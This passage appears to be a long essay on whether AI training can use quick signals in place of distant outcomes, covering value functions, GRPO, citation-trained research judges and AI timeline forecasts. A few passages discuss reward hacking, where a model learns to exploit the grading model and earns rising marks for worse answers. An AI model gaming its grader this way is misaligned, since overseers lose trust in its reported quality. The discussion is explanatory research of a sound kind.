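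A strategist can get good at judging what a rival will do this quarter, and she can measure how good by scoring her forecasts. A manager quickly learns to run a meeting or notice that a project is late. But in hiring, a manager sees how the chosen candidates perform and not how the rejected ones would have performed. Where the clues are weak, a simple formula often does better than a person because it uses them the same way every time. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than experts in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight.

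People find it hard to tell where their own expertise ends. Kahneman thinks that professionals often gain confidence from good feedback on short-term tasks and carry it over to long-term ones. A founder who is right about nearly every sales meeting may trust herself just as much when she chooses a market, though she has made that choice only twice.

But people may still develop skill when feedback is slow. Proliferation specialists foresaw some events decades away, though this may have been luck. Some founders seem to choose good markets more than once, though their reputation may explain their repeated success. If either group is skilled, its members must have had the skill when they started, learned it from other people, or built it from what they could observe before the final results came in.

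## Artificial learners given the same kinds of feedback

Researchers can give identical copies of an AI model different feedback and compare the results, which they can't do with founders. This lets them test each of the founder's quicker signals separately. Most of these experiments use tasks that an AI system finishes within hours, and "long" in this research usually refers to the number of actions in a task. The main exception is work on judging research papers, whose outcomes can take years to appear.

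### Learned value

In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning for language models, a model works on a problem, submits an answer and receives a score. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in a 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, that the model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it submits anything, and that it learns nothing until then. The single score then counts for or against every action, whether that action was good or bad.

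A value function can provide feedback before the final result is known, as it does for Sutton's chess player. If it rates a model's approach to a programming problem as hopeless after a thousand steps, training can immediately penalize the decision to try that approach. Sutskever expects this to make training more efficient, but thinks a model could learn the same things without a value function, "just more slowly."

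Sutskever also suspects that emotions are part of the human value function, an idea close to Damasio's, and that evolution built them in. He thinks training on text might give a model something equivalent, but he isn't sure.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a well-known reasoning model without a value function. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's:

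advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), if 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes everything in the correct answers more likely, including any unnecessary steps. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

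DeepSeek gave two reasons for leaving out the value function. It would have needed a second model about as large as the first, and that model, trained only on final scores, would have had to predict from a half-written answer whether the finished one would be right. Patel pointed out that such predictions are hard in programming, where a model may start with a wrong idea and then correct itself. Sutskever replied that it might be difficult, but that doubting it could be done showed a "lack of faith in deep learning."

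The company also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises why it stopped. The company's researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. When they used another model to judge the steps, the model in training learned to exploit the judging model.

Slow feedback also limited DeepSeek's training. Checking a solution to a software engineering task took so long that the company did little reinforcement learning on such tasks, and the finished model was not much better at them than its predecessor.

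Later experiments suggest that a value function helps most when a learner has few attempts to learn from. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,200 training runs to compare GRPO with a method that uses a value model. Among agents trained to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, those trained with a value model did better by up to 5.9 percentage points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. The two methods tied when each update used 2,048.

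A value model reduces the noise in each update but adds systematic errors of its own, which more attempts can't remove. Wei and colleagues describe the trade-off with an approximate formula:

agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν / B)

- Agreement measures how closely an update points in the direction that would improve the model fastest. A perfect match is 1.
- B is the number of attempts per update.
- ν (nu) is the noise scale. The higher it is, the more attempts the learner needs.
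- c is the agreement the method would reach with unlimited attempts. Errors in the value model lower it.

Without a value model, the noise scale rose steeply with the length of the task. For a simulated running robot, it was 144 for attempts of five actions and 4,032 for attempts of 200. If c is 1, an update based on 1,024 attempts has an agreement of 0.94 in the short task and 0.45 in the long one. To make updates as reliable in the long task as in the short one, the learner needs 28 times as many attempts, each 40 times as long, or about 1,100 times as much experience.

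In the command-line tasks, an agent trained with the value model on 128 attempts per update matched one trained without it on 512, using 91 hours of processor time instead of 342. But the researchers showed the value model the hidden tests that would grade the agent's work, and a founder's adviser has no comparable way to know what the buyer will want in eight years.

A value model can also learn from several endings to the same attempt, whereas a founder can't go back to her company's third year and live through the next five again. *FOCUS* (2026) describes a method that returns to an unfinished attempt, continues it in several ways and records how they turn out. The method chooses the points where this should improve the value estimates most. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches for information, the resulting agent scored 55.4%, 7.2 points above the best alternative with the same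 limit on generated text.

GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, which takes a lot of computation when each attempt is long and wastes capacity when most of the computers sit idle waiting for the slowest one. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) brought back the value model so that an agent could learn from one attempt per task. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used one attempt per task, but without a value model. It kept training stable for 6,000 updates by comparing each score with the average across many different tasks.

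Another approach assigns no credit to individual actions. In *Agentic ESOpt*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small random changes to a whole model, tested each altered copy on the task, and moved the original towards the changes that scored well. This is nearly the same test that Cotra uses to define the effective horizon. On Sudoku puzzles that needed 5 or 10 moves, the method did about as well as reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. On puzzles that needed 15 moves, it did 12.5% better than the best version of GRPO, though the evaluation used only 32 puzzles of each length. Spreading one score over many actions evidently hurts performance, and a learned value function is only one way to avoid this.

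### Other people's judgement

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models to judge research, using citations as a public record of what scientists think of one another's work. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. Each pair contained two papers from the same field and about the same time, one with far more citations than the other. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked the paper it expected to have more citations. It received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

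The researchers tested each pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right paper both times. Someone guessing at random would score 25%. One small model scored only 5% before training and 62% afterwards. The main judge, a model with 30 billion parameters, started from a much higher level:

| Test | Before training | After training |
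|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at an AI conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |

A language model may have been trained on text about a famous paper before it judges the abstract, so the test on papers from 2025 is especially useful. Tong and colleagues still found an improvement when they used only papers that came out after the original model's release. They also found an improvement of 8 to 12 points when they matched papers by author and institution or by topic. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64% to 71% on physics, so some of what it learned applies across fields.

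The judge therefore learned, to some extent, to predict which papers scientists will cite. Its much higher accuracy isn't directly comparable with the 54% that NIH reviewers' scores achieved, because that figure is for telling apart grants already in the best 20%, whereas Tong and colleagues chose pairs of papers with a large difference in citations. Papers from 2025 also had little time to collect citations, so the result for those papers reflects early popularity more than lasting influence.

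A strong enough model may not need training on citations. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The 1.1-point gap between it and the trained model could easily be chance on a test of 1,000 pairs.

The team then used a smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes research ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several possible follow-up studies. The judge compares every idea with every other, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, one that won five of its seven comparisons would earn 0.71. Training across 4,000 starting papers taught the model to write ideas that tend to win these comparisons.

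Tong and colleagues had three other language models choose which idea had more potential, one from the trained idea generator or one from the same model before training. The majority chose the trained model's idea 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% when the starting papers came from later months. After training, the model's ideas won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from the three evaluating models, up from 30.3% before.

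But the researchers acknowledge that nobody had carried out the ideas. Language models may be biased toward the same topics or phrases, so an idea that four of them rate highly could still fail in the laboratory. The judge learned from years of citations, but the idea generator learned only from the judge, like a student whose adviser approves her proposals but never sees the experiments.

Citations combine the tastes of thousands of people, but a model can also learn the taste of one person. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to each compare 15 pairs of proposals. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, and learns how much weight each researcher gives each criterion. It starts from weights that fit the whole field, so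 it only has to learn how the individual differs.

Suppose proposal A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, and proposal B scores 3 and 5. A researcher who gives novelty twice the weight of generality prefers A, because the weighted difference is 2 × (5 − 3) + (2 − 5) = 1. If she reverses the weights, the difference is −4 and she prefers B. The system can also learn exceptions, such as when a researcher values novelty only if the method looks feasible.

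With these few comparisons, the system could capture researchers' opposite preferences about the same pair of proposals. In a trial, personalised rankings also showed users more proposals that they went on to explore. Fifteen comparisons are enough to learn a researcher's preferences for the same reason that about fourteen plans were enough for the founder to learn an investor's, but they can't establish which researcher has the better taste.

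### Models that grade their own work

DeepSeek's model learned to check and correct its own reasoning, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It learned this because answers that included such checks were more often right, and correct answers earned rewards. A learner can therefore gain some skill at self-evaluation from outcome feedback, if it gets enough of it.

DeepSeek used fixed rules to mark mathematics, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one, but no such rule can mark an essay. The company warned that when another model does the grading, the model in training increasingly finds ways to get high marks without doing better work, which is called *reward hacking*. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek relied on examples written by people and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

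A simple calculation shows why stopping early helps. Suppose half of a model's answers are sound, nearly half are weak, and one in a thousand is wrong but very persuasive. The grader scores sound answers 0.8, weak ones 0.2, and persuasive wrong ones 1. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its score, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Sound answers | Persuasive wrong answers | Average grade |
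|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 98% | 2% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 85% | 15% | 0.83 |
| 30 | 38% | 62% | 0.92 |
| 40 | 6% | 94% | 0.99 |

The grader scores nearly all the early answers correctly, and training on its grades improves the answers for ten rounds. After that, the answers get worse while the grades keep rising, so the decline can't be detected from the grades alone. A model that grades itself is especially prone to this problem, because whatever causes mistakes in its answers is likely to cause mistakes in its grading too. More frequent feedback then only makes the model reach the bad answers sooner.

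Tong and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to self-grading. They trained their idea generator again with a different judge, a smaller model from the same family that had not been trained on citations. The three outside models preferred the resulting ideas to the original model's 73.0% of the time, compared with 81.5% when the judge had been trained on citations. An untrained idea generator would win half the time, so most of the apparent improvement came without any information about which papers had succeeded.

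This could mean that the original models already contained a good deal of information about promising research and needed only training to use it. Another possible explanation is that they learned to write ideas that language models rate highly. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations only by carrying out some of the ideas.

### Milestones and shorter tasks

Long tasks usually involve harder decisions as well as more of them, so a model's failure on a long task doesn't prove that length was the problem. To separate the two, Kim, Cho and colleagues (*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, 2026, presented at ICML) built tasks that required the same rules and reasoning at every step and differed only in the number of actions needed to finish. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. The model had more chances to make a mistake, and credit assignment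 became harder.

Kim and colleagues found two remedies that worked in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. One was to divide the goal into subgoals. The other was to let the agent take larger actions, each combining several steps, so that it makes fewer decisions before the result. The founder also makes fewer decisions when she hires a sales manager instead of planning every call.

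An agent doesn't easily discover useful bundles of steps by itself. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning failed to teach models how many steps to bundle. A method that guided the bundling raised success rates by 7 to 31% on two sets of text-based tasks, and it matched the final performance of the best competing method with about a quarter of the training steps.

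Credit for partial progress helps a model learn from more of its attempts. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), a model trained only on final results could learn from about 0.2% of its attempts, compared with about 95% for a model given credit for partial progress.

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents could also often complete longer tasks than any they had trained on. This matters for work with distant outcomes because a learner that can transfer its skill doesn't have to practise at full length. *h1* (2025) presents a theoretical result from a simplified model, in which a learner that starts with short tasks and moves on to longer ones needs exponentially fewer attempts than one that trains on the longest task from the start, and does as well as one that receives a reward at every step.

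Suppose a model gets each step right 60% of the time and any mistake makes the whole task fail. It will complete a 20-step task about once in 27,000 attempts (0.6²⁰), but a five-step task about once in 13. If practice on five-step tasks raises its accuracy to 95% a step, it will complete the 20-step task 36% of the time without having practised it.

The calculation assumes that step six is no harder than step one. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) gives a counterexample. A small language model trained to imitate correct solutions to four-step tasks completed all of them, but only 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones. Accumulated mistakes can't fully explain this, because even when the researchers supplied a correct history, the model chose the right next action only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in 16-step tasks. The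 longer tasks also required the model to keep track of more material, and it did better after training at the longer lengths.

Kim and colleagues' findings may differ because they used reinforcement learning, where an agent sees the results of its own mistakes, or because their tasks changed less as they grew. Real projects change a lot as they grow. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a post by a researcher with experience at METR, points out that a ten-line function is easy to specify and check, while a month's work may involve talking to the people who want it and writing code that others can maintain. METR also tries to avoid tasks that simply split into shorter ones, since a set of ten short mathematics problems isn't equivalent to one long problem.

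The founder may make the same kind of decision several hundred times in a year of sales calls, so skill at one call should transfer to the whole year. Choosing a market is a different kind of decision, and practice at calls might not make her any better at it.

### Learning from finished projects

Artificial learners can train on archives of long projects that have already ended, to a far greater extent than any person has. Some of the citations in Tong and colleagues' data took years to accumulate, but all of them were available when the judge was trained. A scientist who spent ten minutes on each of the 720,341 pairs and worked 2,000 hours a year would need 60 years to finish. The judge's score rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the data.

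Archives of research papers can provide practice at doing research as well as judging it. *KLong* (2026) describes a system that collects finished papers and automatically turns them into training tasks with detailed marking schemes. The developers used a stronger model to produce thousands of long worked examples. They cut these into overlapping pieces short enough to train on, then used reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits. The agent gets marks within hours for work modelled on projects that may have taken researchers months, though it can meet a marking scheme without discovering anything.

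Fan and colleagues found a way to use hindsight without distorting judgements about the future. In their system, a student model judges a proposal, and a teacher model then looks at what happened later, including experimental results and citations. If the student gave the proposal a high novelty score just because it claimed to be new, the teacher might change the student's written instructions to require evidence. A separate check rejects any instruction that reveals an outcome. The student then judges new proposals using only what a reader could have known at the time.

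People learn from finished projects too, in case studies and biographies, but they often know the ending before they start. A model can judge thousands of cases with the ending hidden, then learn from how each one turned out, as the chess student does when she covers a master's next move. This only works if the ending wasn't in the model's earlier training data, which is hard to guarantee for famous cases.

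An archive also can't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. If the software founders with the most money had mostly chosen large hospitals as customers, a model trained on their records might attribute to that choice success that came from the money. The archive would also lack many of the worst ideas and some of the best, because nobody funded them. A model that learns by acting can try the options people neglected, but with a company it would still have to wait eight years for the result.

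Connecting early actions with late results is hard even with a huge archive of data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained standard methods on as many as a billion recorded steps of behaviour, but the methods still failed at complex long tasks, even with larger models. They started to improve with more data only when the researchers shortened the chain between action and result, partly by adding up the rewards over several steps before using the next value estimate. In a 1,000-step task, adding up rewards 50 steps at a time reduces the chain from 1,000 estimates to 20, which gives errors far fewer places to build up.

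## The argument that the effective horizon is short, premise by premise

If founders and scientists learn mostly from quick signals, a machine might do the same, and training it would take far less computation than the long wait for outcomes suggests. The argument has five steps:

1. Some people become skilled at tasks whose outcomes take years.
2. They see too few outcomes to learn this skill from outcomes alone.
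3. They therefore learned it mostly from quicker signals.
4. Developers can give artificial learners the same kinds of signals.
5. Artificial learners can use these signals well enough to acquire the skill.

If all of this is true, the effective horizon for founding a company or choosing a research question could be hours or days, even though the nominal horizon is years. In Cotra's forecast, moving from the long horizon band to the medium one lowers the median training computation by a factor of about 3,000.

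If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Even if a step is false, the effective horizon could be short for another reason, so machines might not have to wait for outcomes.

### Whether people have the skill

One can reasonably doubt that people become skilled at tasks whose results take years. Fixed ability and reputation could explain most of why successful founders succeed again, and the proliferation specialists may have been lucky. If nobody has long-range skill, people's careers are no evidence that it can be learned from quick signals.

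For a forecast of when AI will be able to do human work, however, a lack of human skill at long-range judgement makes the machine's task easier. Suppose companies succeed 18% of the time whichever market the founder chooses. A machine can then match a human founder without any long-range judgement, as long as it runs the company competently from week to week, which it can learn from quick feedback. Doubt about human skill matters more to anyone who wants a machine that chooses markets better than people do, because no human example would show that this is possible.

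### How much a few finished projects can teach

A founder gets less than four bits of information about 2,000 decisions from starting five companies. But people who do research well have usually finished several projects of similar length, and students who have written only short essays often struggle with their first long piece of work. Perhaps a few long projects are enough, because people learn a lot from each one.

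Someone can finish a project without learning its outcome, though. A doctoral student who completes a five-year project has practised planning, keeping records and recovering from failed experiments, and has seen most of the results of that practice along the way. She still doesn't know whether her question was worth five years, so she has mostly received intermediate feedback.

The objection is right that some lessons come up only in long projects. If the student labels her samples carelessly in the first year, she may not suffer for it until the fourth, when she can't reproduce her figures. No series of one-week exercises would teach her this. A machine might also need some practice on full-length projects, especially since agents trained on short tasks have transferred their skill to longer ones in only some experiments.

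A person can learn enough from three such projects in fifteen years, but a machine that needed three million could not get them. It is therefore important to know how much a learner gains from each example.

### What evolution supplies

Quick signals may teach people so much only because evolution prepared them to learn. Cotra based the case for long horizons on this possibility. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, trained on 400,000 years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, makes the same simple kind of adjustment after every batch of examples, whereas a person can reason about what an example means. Cotra doubted that researchers could hand-design a method that learns as efficiently as people do.

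Developers might instead use *meta-learning*, which applies the standard method to train a model to learn well. To find out whether a small change has made the model better at picking up complicated skills, they might have to watch it learn for months or years. Feedback seems to have been similarly slow in natural selection, which tested brains over whole lives, in generations that averaged several months or years. Over hundreds of millions of generations, it could improve attention, motivation and brain development. Cotra therefore treated a horizon of months or years as the default for training an efficient learner, but accepted that it might turn out much shorter.

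Cotra also sketched what such training could look like. Copies of an agent might compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years before receiving a score. Or a model might spend subjective years, which could be only hours of real time, trying to write a novel before a person judged the result.

If this is right, the founder learns from quick signals, but with a brain that took a very long time to evolve. A machine would need some substitute for that history. AI Futures Project likewise counts evolution as one of people's two deeper advantages over AI, because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years on long tasks such as finding mates and avoiding predators.

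Evolution can't have given the founder any knowledge specific to hospitals, however. It may have given her a sense of whom to trust and when a listener is losing interest, as well as a general ability to learn and reason. She must have got the rest of her skill some other way.

People also inherit little information from evolution. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, which has to describe the whole body as well as the brain. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 400,000 times the number of bytes in the genome. The genome may therefore hold relatively few lessons that take a lifetime to test.

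Suppose a machine needs one five-year lesson for every byte of the genome, and all its other lessons are short. Cotra's medium-band figures imply about 10¹⁴ lessons in total, so only one lesson in roughly 130,000 would take five years. These long lessons would add just 20 minutes to the average lesson length.

One lesson per byte is a guess, and evolution may have needed thousands of lives to settle some bytes. Cotra considered using genome size to limit the number of long lessons but remained somewhat sceptical. Mice have genomes nearly the same size as ours. If genome size determined the cost of training, researchers in 2020 could have spent less than $3 million to train a small model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does. Cotra's main formula gives $200 million. Several groups had tried meta-learning by then, and none had come close to human speed.

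### What culture supplies

Culture stores the outcomes of other people's decisions. The founder's effective horizon can be short because earlier founders have already waited for the results.

This weakens the argument as an account of how people first discovered these skills, but it may help a machine learn them. A language model that predicts the next word of a business history gets feedback on every word, even if the history describes a forty-year career. The model can therefore learn written lessons with an effective horizon of about a second, though not lessons that nobody wrote down.

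A machine also can't learn from outcomes that don't exist yet. In a two-year-old market, it can either reason from what it knows about similar markets or wait, just as a human founder can.

### Getting the signals to a machine

Many of the quicker signals come only as fast as people act. A sales meeting takes an hour, and a hospital may take fourteen months to sign. These waits are short compared with eight years, but long for a computer. Ten million practice meetings with real finance directors would occupy 5,000 of them full-time for a year.

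Cotra's answer was to train a second model, a *reward model*, to predict what people would approve of. Experienced salespeople might judge 50,000 recorded meetings, and the reward model would then judge millions of simulated ones. This helps most when recognising good work is easier to learn than doing it. Cotra compared this to raising a child, who brushes her teeth because her parents approve and benefits decades later.

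Tong and colleagues' work on scientific taste shows that developers can give a machine large numbers of other people's judgements. But people may have to keep making new judgements to prevent reward hacking, which would again limit training to the speed of human judgement.

### Learning from fewer examples

AI Futures Project says people's other deep advantage is data efficiency, since they can learn from a few examples where neural networks have needed very many. Data efficiency is separate from the horizon. In Cotra's formula, quick signals reduce H, the length of each lesson, but not the number of lessons.

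Suppose a person needs 2,000 lessons to become good at some kind of decision, and a machine needs a million times as many. Each lesson takes eight years if the learner waits for the outcome, or one day if a quick signal is good enough.

| Learner | Total experience with outcomes | Total experience with quick signals |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 16,000 years | 5.5 years |
| Machine | 16 billion years | 5.5 million years |

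Quick signals reduce the experience both learners need by the same factor, about 2,900. The person can now learn the skill early in a career, but the machine still needs 5.5 million years of experience, about 14 times as much as AlphaStar had.

Whether that is feasible depends on where the lessons come from. AlphaStar could play many simulated games of StarCraft at once against copies of itself. AI Futures Project gives the example of having an AI complete a billion different video games. There aren't that many games, and at ten hours each they would take ten billion hours. Sales meetings present a similar problem unless a simulation of the finance director is realistic enough to learn from.

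People's success with quick signals is therefore only weak evidence that a machine can learn from the same number of signals. The gap between people and machines may be smaller for a model that has already learned a lot from text. Fan and colleagues' system, for instance, needed only 15 comparisons to learn something about a researcher's taste.

In a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected AI systems eventually to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than they need today. But Cotra expected such systems to emerge after AI had already taken over AI research, so developers could not count on this efficiency to help them automate that research.

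### Cotra's reasons for expecting shorter horizons

Although the comparison with evolution suggested a horizon of years, Cotra listed six ways it might turn out shorter. One was human feedback and demonstrations, and the other five don't require anyone to judge the model's work more quickly.

A long-term decision may consist of short steps of reasoning. A founder might realize she has no idea how to win more customers, conclude that her company isn't worth much, decide that an offer for it is good, and sell. A model could learn to take each kind of step well, combine thousands of them into one careful decision, and then learn to reach the same decision directly. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in much the same way, by searching through many possible moves and learning to imitate the result of the search. But AlphaZero was also trained on who won each game, and nobody can check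 a founder's reasoning that reliably.

Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of addition can add numbers longer than any it has practised on. Similarly, people make plans that extend well beyond one generation, although natural selection could hardly have acted on such plans directly.

In other cases the long-range part of a task may be simple. Cotra imagined a robot with a complicated body that earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to walk is hard but gives immediate feedback. Learning to go left takes 10,000 steps per lesson, but there is very little to learn. If N lessons concern walking and M concern direction, the average horizon is roughly

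(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

With a million lessons in walking and a hundred in direction, this comes to about two steps. Cotra acknowledged that the example is artificial, but something similar happened with OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota. Matches took about 20 minutes, yet the program beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy did not matter. A founder can't rely on this, because a company in a market with no money will fail even if its sales calls are excellent.

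Parts of a job may have short horizons to begin with. An investor who studies a new company for three days before deciding whether to invest is working on a three-day problem, although it takes longer to find out whether the decision was right.

Finally, the model need not run while developers wait for the results of its decisions. If it chooses a market in an afternoon and the company then takes eight years to succeed or fail, developers pay for only an afternoon of computation. This can greatly shorten the effective horizon in Cotra's sense, but developers still have to wait eight years for the result. Pausing the model would therefore help most with decisions whose consequences can be simulated with little computation.

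Cotra expected these methods to need a lot of infrastructure and know-how, and thought horizons of a few minutes were more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

### Averaging long and short lessons

A real job requires skills with many different horizons. Cotra described three views of how they might average out.

On one view, a model does nearly all its learning by predicting text or other data, which gives feedback at every step. It then needs very little extra training to become good at anything else, so the average horizon stays short. On the opposite view, some skills, especially learning itself, can only be learned slowly and need a fixed share of the data, such as 1% or 10%. If 1% of lessons last a year, the average horizon is at least 3.65 days, however short the rest are.

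The remaining view lies between the two. Short skills partly carry over to longer ones, so the model needs fewer and fewer lessons as they get longer. A fraction q of the lessons has the shortest horizon, a fraction q of what remains has the next shortest, and so on. Cotra applied this to horizons from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. Taking ten horizons, each ten times as long as the one before, and giving whatever is left to the longest reproduces Cotra's results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8:

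| q | Share of lessons lasting 32 years | Average horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days |
| 0.8 | 0.00005% | 15 minutes |

The average at q = 0.2 is about 150,000 times as long as at q = 0.8, and no one has measured q for any job. Even at q = 0.8, the one lesson in two million that lasts 32 years accounts for more than half of the average. Cotra began the project leaning towards the view that long lessons dominate, and ended it very unsure. To Cotra, different intuitions on this question seemed to explain much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive.

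A simpler mix of lessons shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose 99% of the lessons needed to run a company last an hour, 0.9% last a month and 0.1% last five years.

| Length of lesson | Share of lessons | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99% | 1.0 hour |
| 1 month | 0.9% | 6.6 hours |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 43.8 hours |

The average lesson takes 51.4 hours, or about 2.1 days. Five years is about 850 times as long, so someone who assumed that every lesson takes as long as the company does would greatly overestimate the time required. But the five-year lessons, though only one in a thousand, account for 85% of the average.

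Making the hour-long lessons quicker would therefore save almost nothing. Turning the five-year lessons into hour-long ones would cut the average to 7.6 hours, while raising the share of five-year lessons to 1% would increase it to more than 18 days. Developers might instead replace each five-year lesson with eleven one-week milestones, the number needed if a milestone has a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome. Total experience would then fall to less than a fifth of its original amount, provided the milestones didn't miss an important effect.

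The argument depends on whether a few lessons, such as how to recognise a market that will still exist in eight years, can be learned only by waiting, and on how many of them a machine would need. We can learn little about either question from the founder's many sales calls.

### How forecasters have revised their views

One reason Cotra moved the expected date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 was that the first transformative systems no longer seemed to need an efficient way of learning new skills. It might be enough for them to speed up AI research, where code is plentiful and tests are quick, so she could set aside the comparison with evolution without rebutting it.

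The 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's biggest error was underestimating how quickly better methods would make training more efficient. Cotra assumed a gain of about 30% a year, but the true figure was about 200%. Together with larger data centres and longer training runs, these gains made effective compute grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the factor of 3.6 implied by Cotra's forecast.

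The faster the growth, the less the horizon affects the forecast dates. Covering the factor of about 3,000 between the medium and long bands takes more than six years at 3.6 times a year, but about three and a half at 10.7 times a year. The retrospective also reports that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the forecast, because the higher and lower estimates roughly cancelled out.

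In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best models would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too low. A model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year, and gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by then.

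Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term to mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

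Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), who had written a successor to Cotra's model in 2023, also updated strongly towards earlier dates in *Updates from METR report*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes similar changes of mind by Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and Christiano, a technical adviser on Cotra's 2020 report, predicts very rapid progress very soon.

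These are large revisions by people who know the subject well, but they are based on how much AI is speeding up research and how fast its abilities are growing, not on measurements of the effective horizon.

### Whether recent progress tests the argument

AI systems now complete software projects that would take a person months. They may have found ways to avoid working with distant results, so completing these projects doesn't prove that they have learned to do it.

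Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such way. The AI writes tests for the software, tries something, sees which tests fail and tries again. It can recover from many bad decisions because the tests reveal most of them before they do much harm. As of March 2026, the post estimated that publicly available models had an even chance of completing software projects that would take a person between a month and several years, if the work was easy to check and needed few new ideas.

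The same system did less well where ideas mattered. It did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on two large software projects, but made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress on a difficult AI research problem where others had already found most of the easy improvements. It spent most of its time on small adjustments and was poor at choosing which ideas to pursue.

Dividing up the work is another way to shorten the effective horizon. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argued that very few tasks really take a year, just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred half-minute tasks. AI Futures Project similarly notes that Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook one stage at a time, from programming the website to raising money and hiring. A mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year may be an exception. AI agents could act as managers, keeping careful records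 and handing out pieces of work to other agents. Cotra doubted that this would work completely, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

Both methods support part of the argument, because they show that a system can carry out a very long project when quick feedback is accurate. But a test that a program passes or fails is much better feedback than a founder gets, and she can't find out whether she chose the right project by dividing it into stages. Zuckerberg could tell within days whether the website worked, but not whether it would become a global company.

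The retrospective on Cotra's forecast concludes that the "seconds" anchor is wrong because, going by METR's results, AI has already passed it. This treats METR's time horizon as if it were Cotra's effective horizon. If anything, a model that learned mainly from feedback within seconds and could still complete a week-long task would be evidence that quick feedback can teach the skills needed for long tasks.

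Tests of judgement are more relevant, and AI has done worse on them. In METR's November 2026 update, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Even these tasks test only whether a model agrees with experts today, and no one yet knows which evaluations will prove useful in five years.

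How models acquire judgement may be better evidence about the effective horizon than how much judgement they have. Redwood Research suggests that, outside areas where developers have done a lot of reinforcement learning, taste improves mostly through *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, models are gaining some judgement from lessons about a second long, as Cotra's most optimistic view of mixed horizons would predict. But in the same post, Redwood finds that taste improves more slowly than other abilities and doesn't carry over well from one field to another, as we would expect if some of it has to come from longer lessons.

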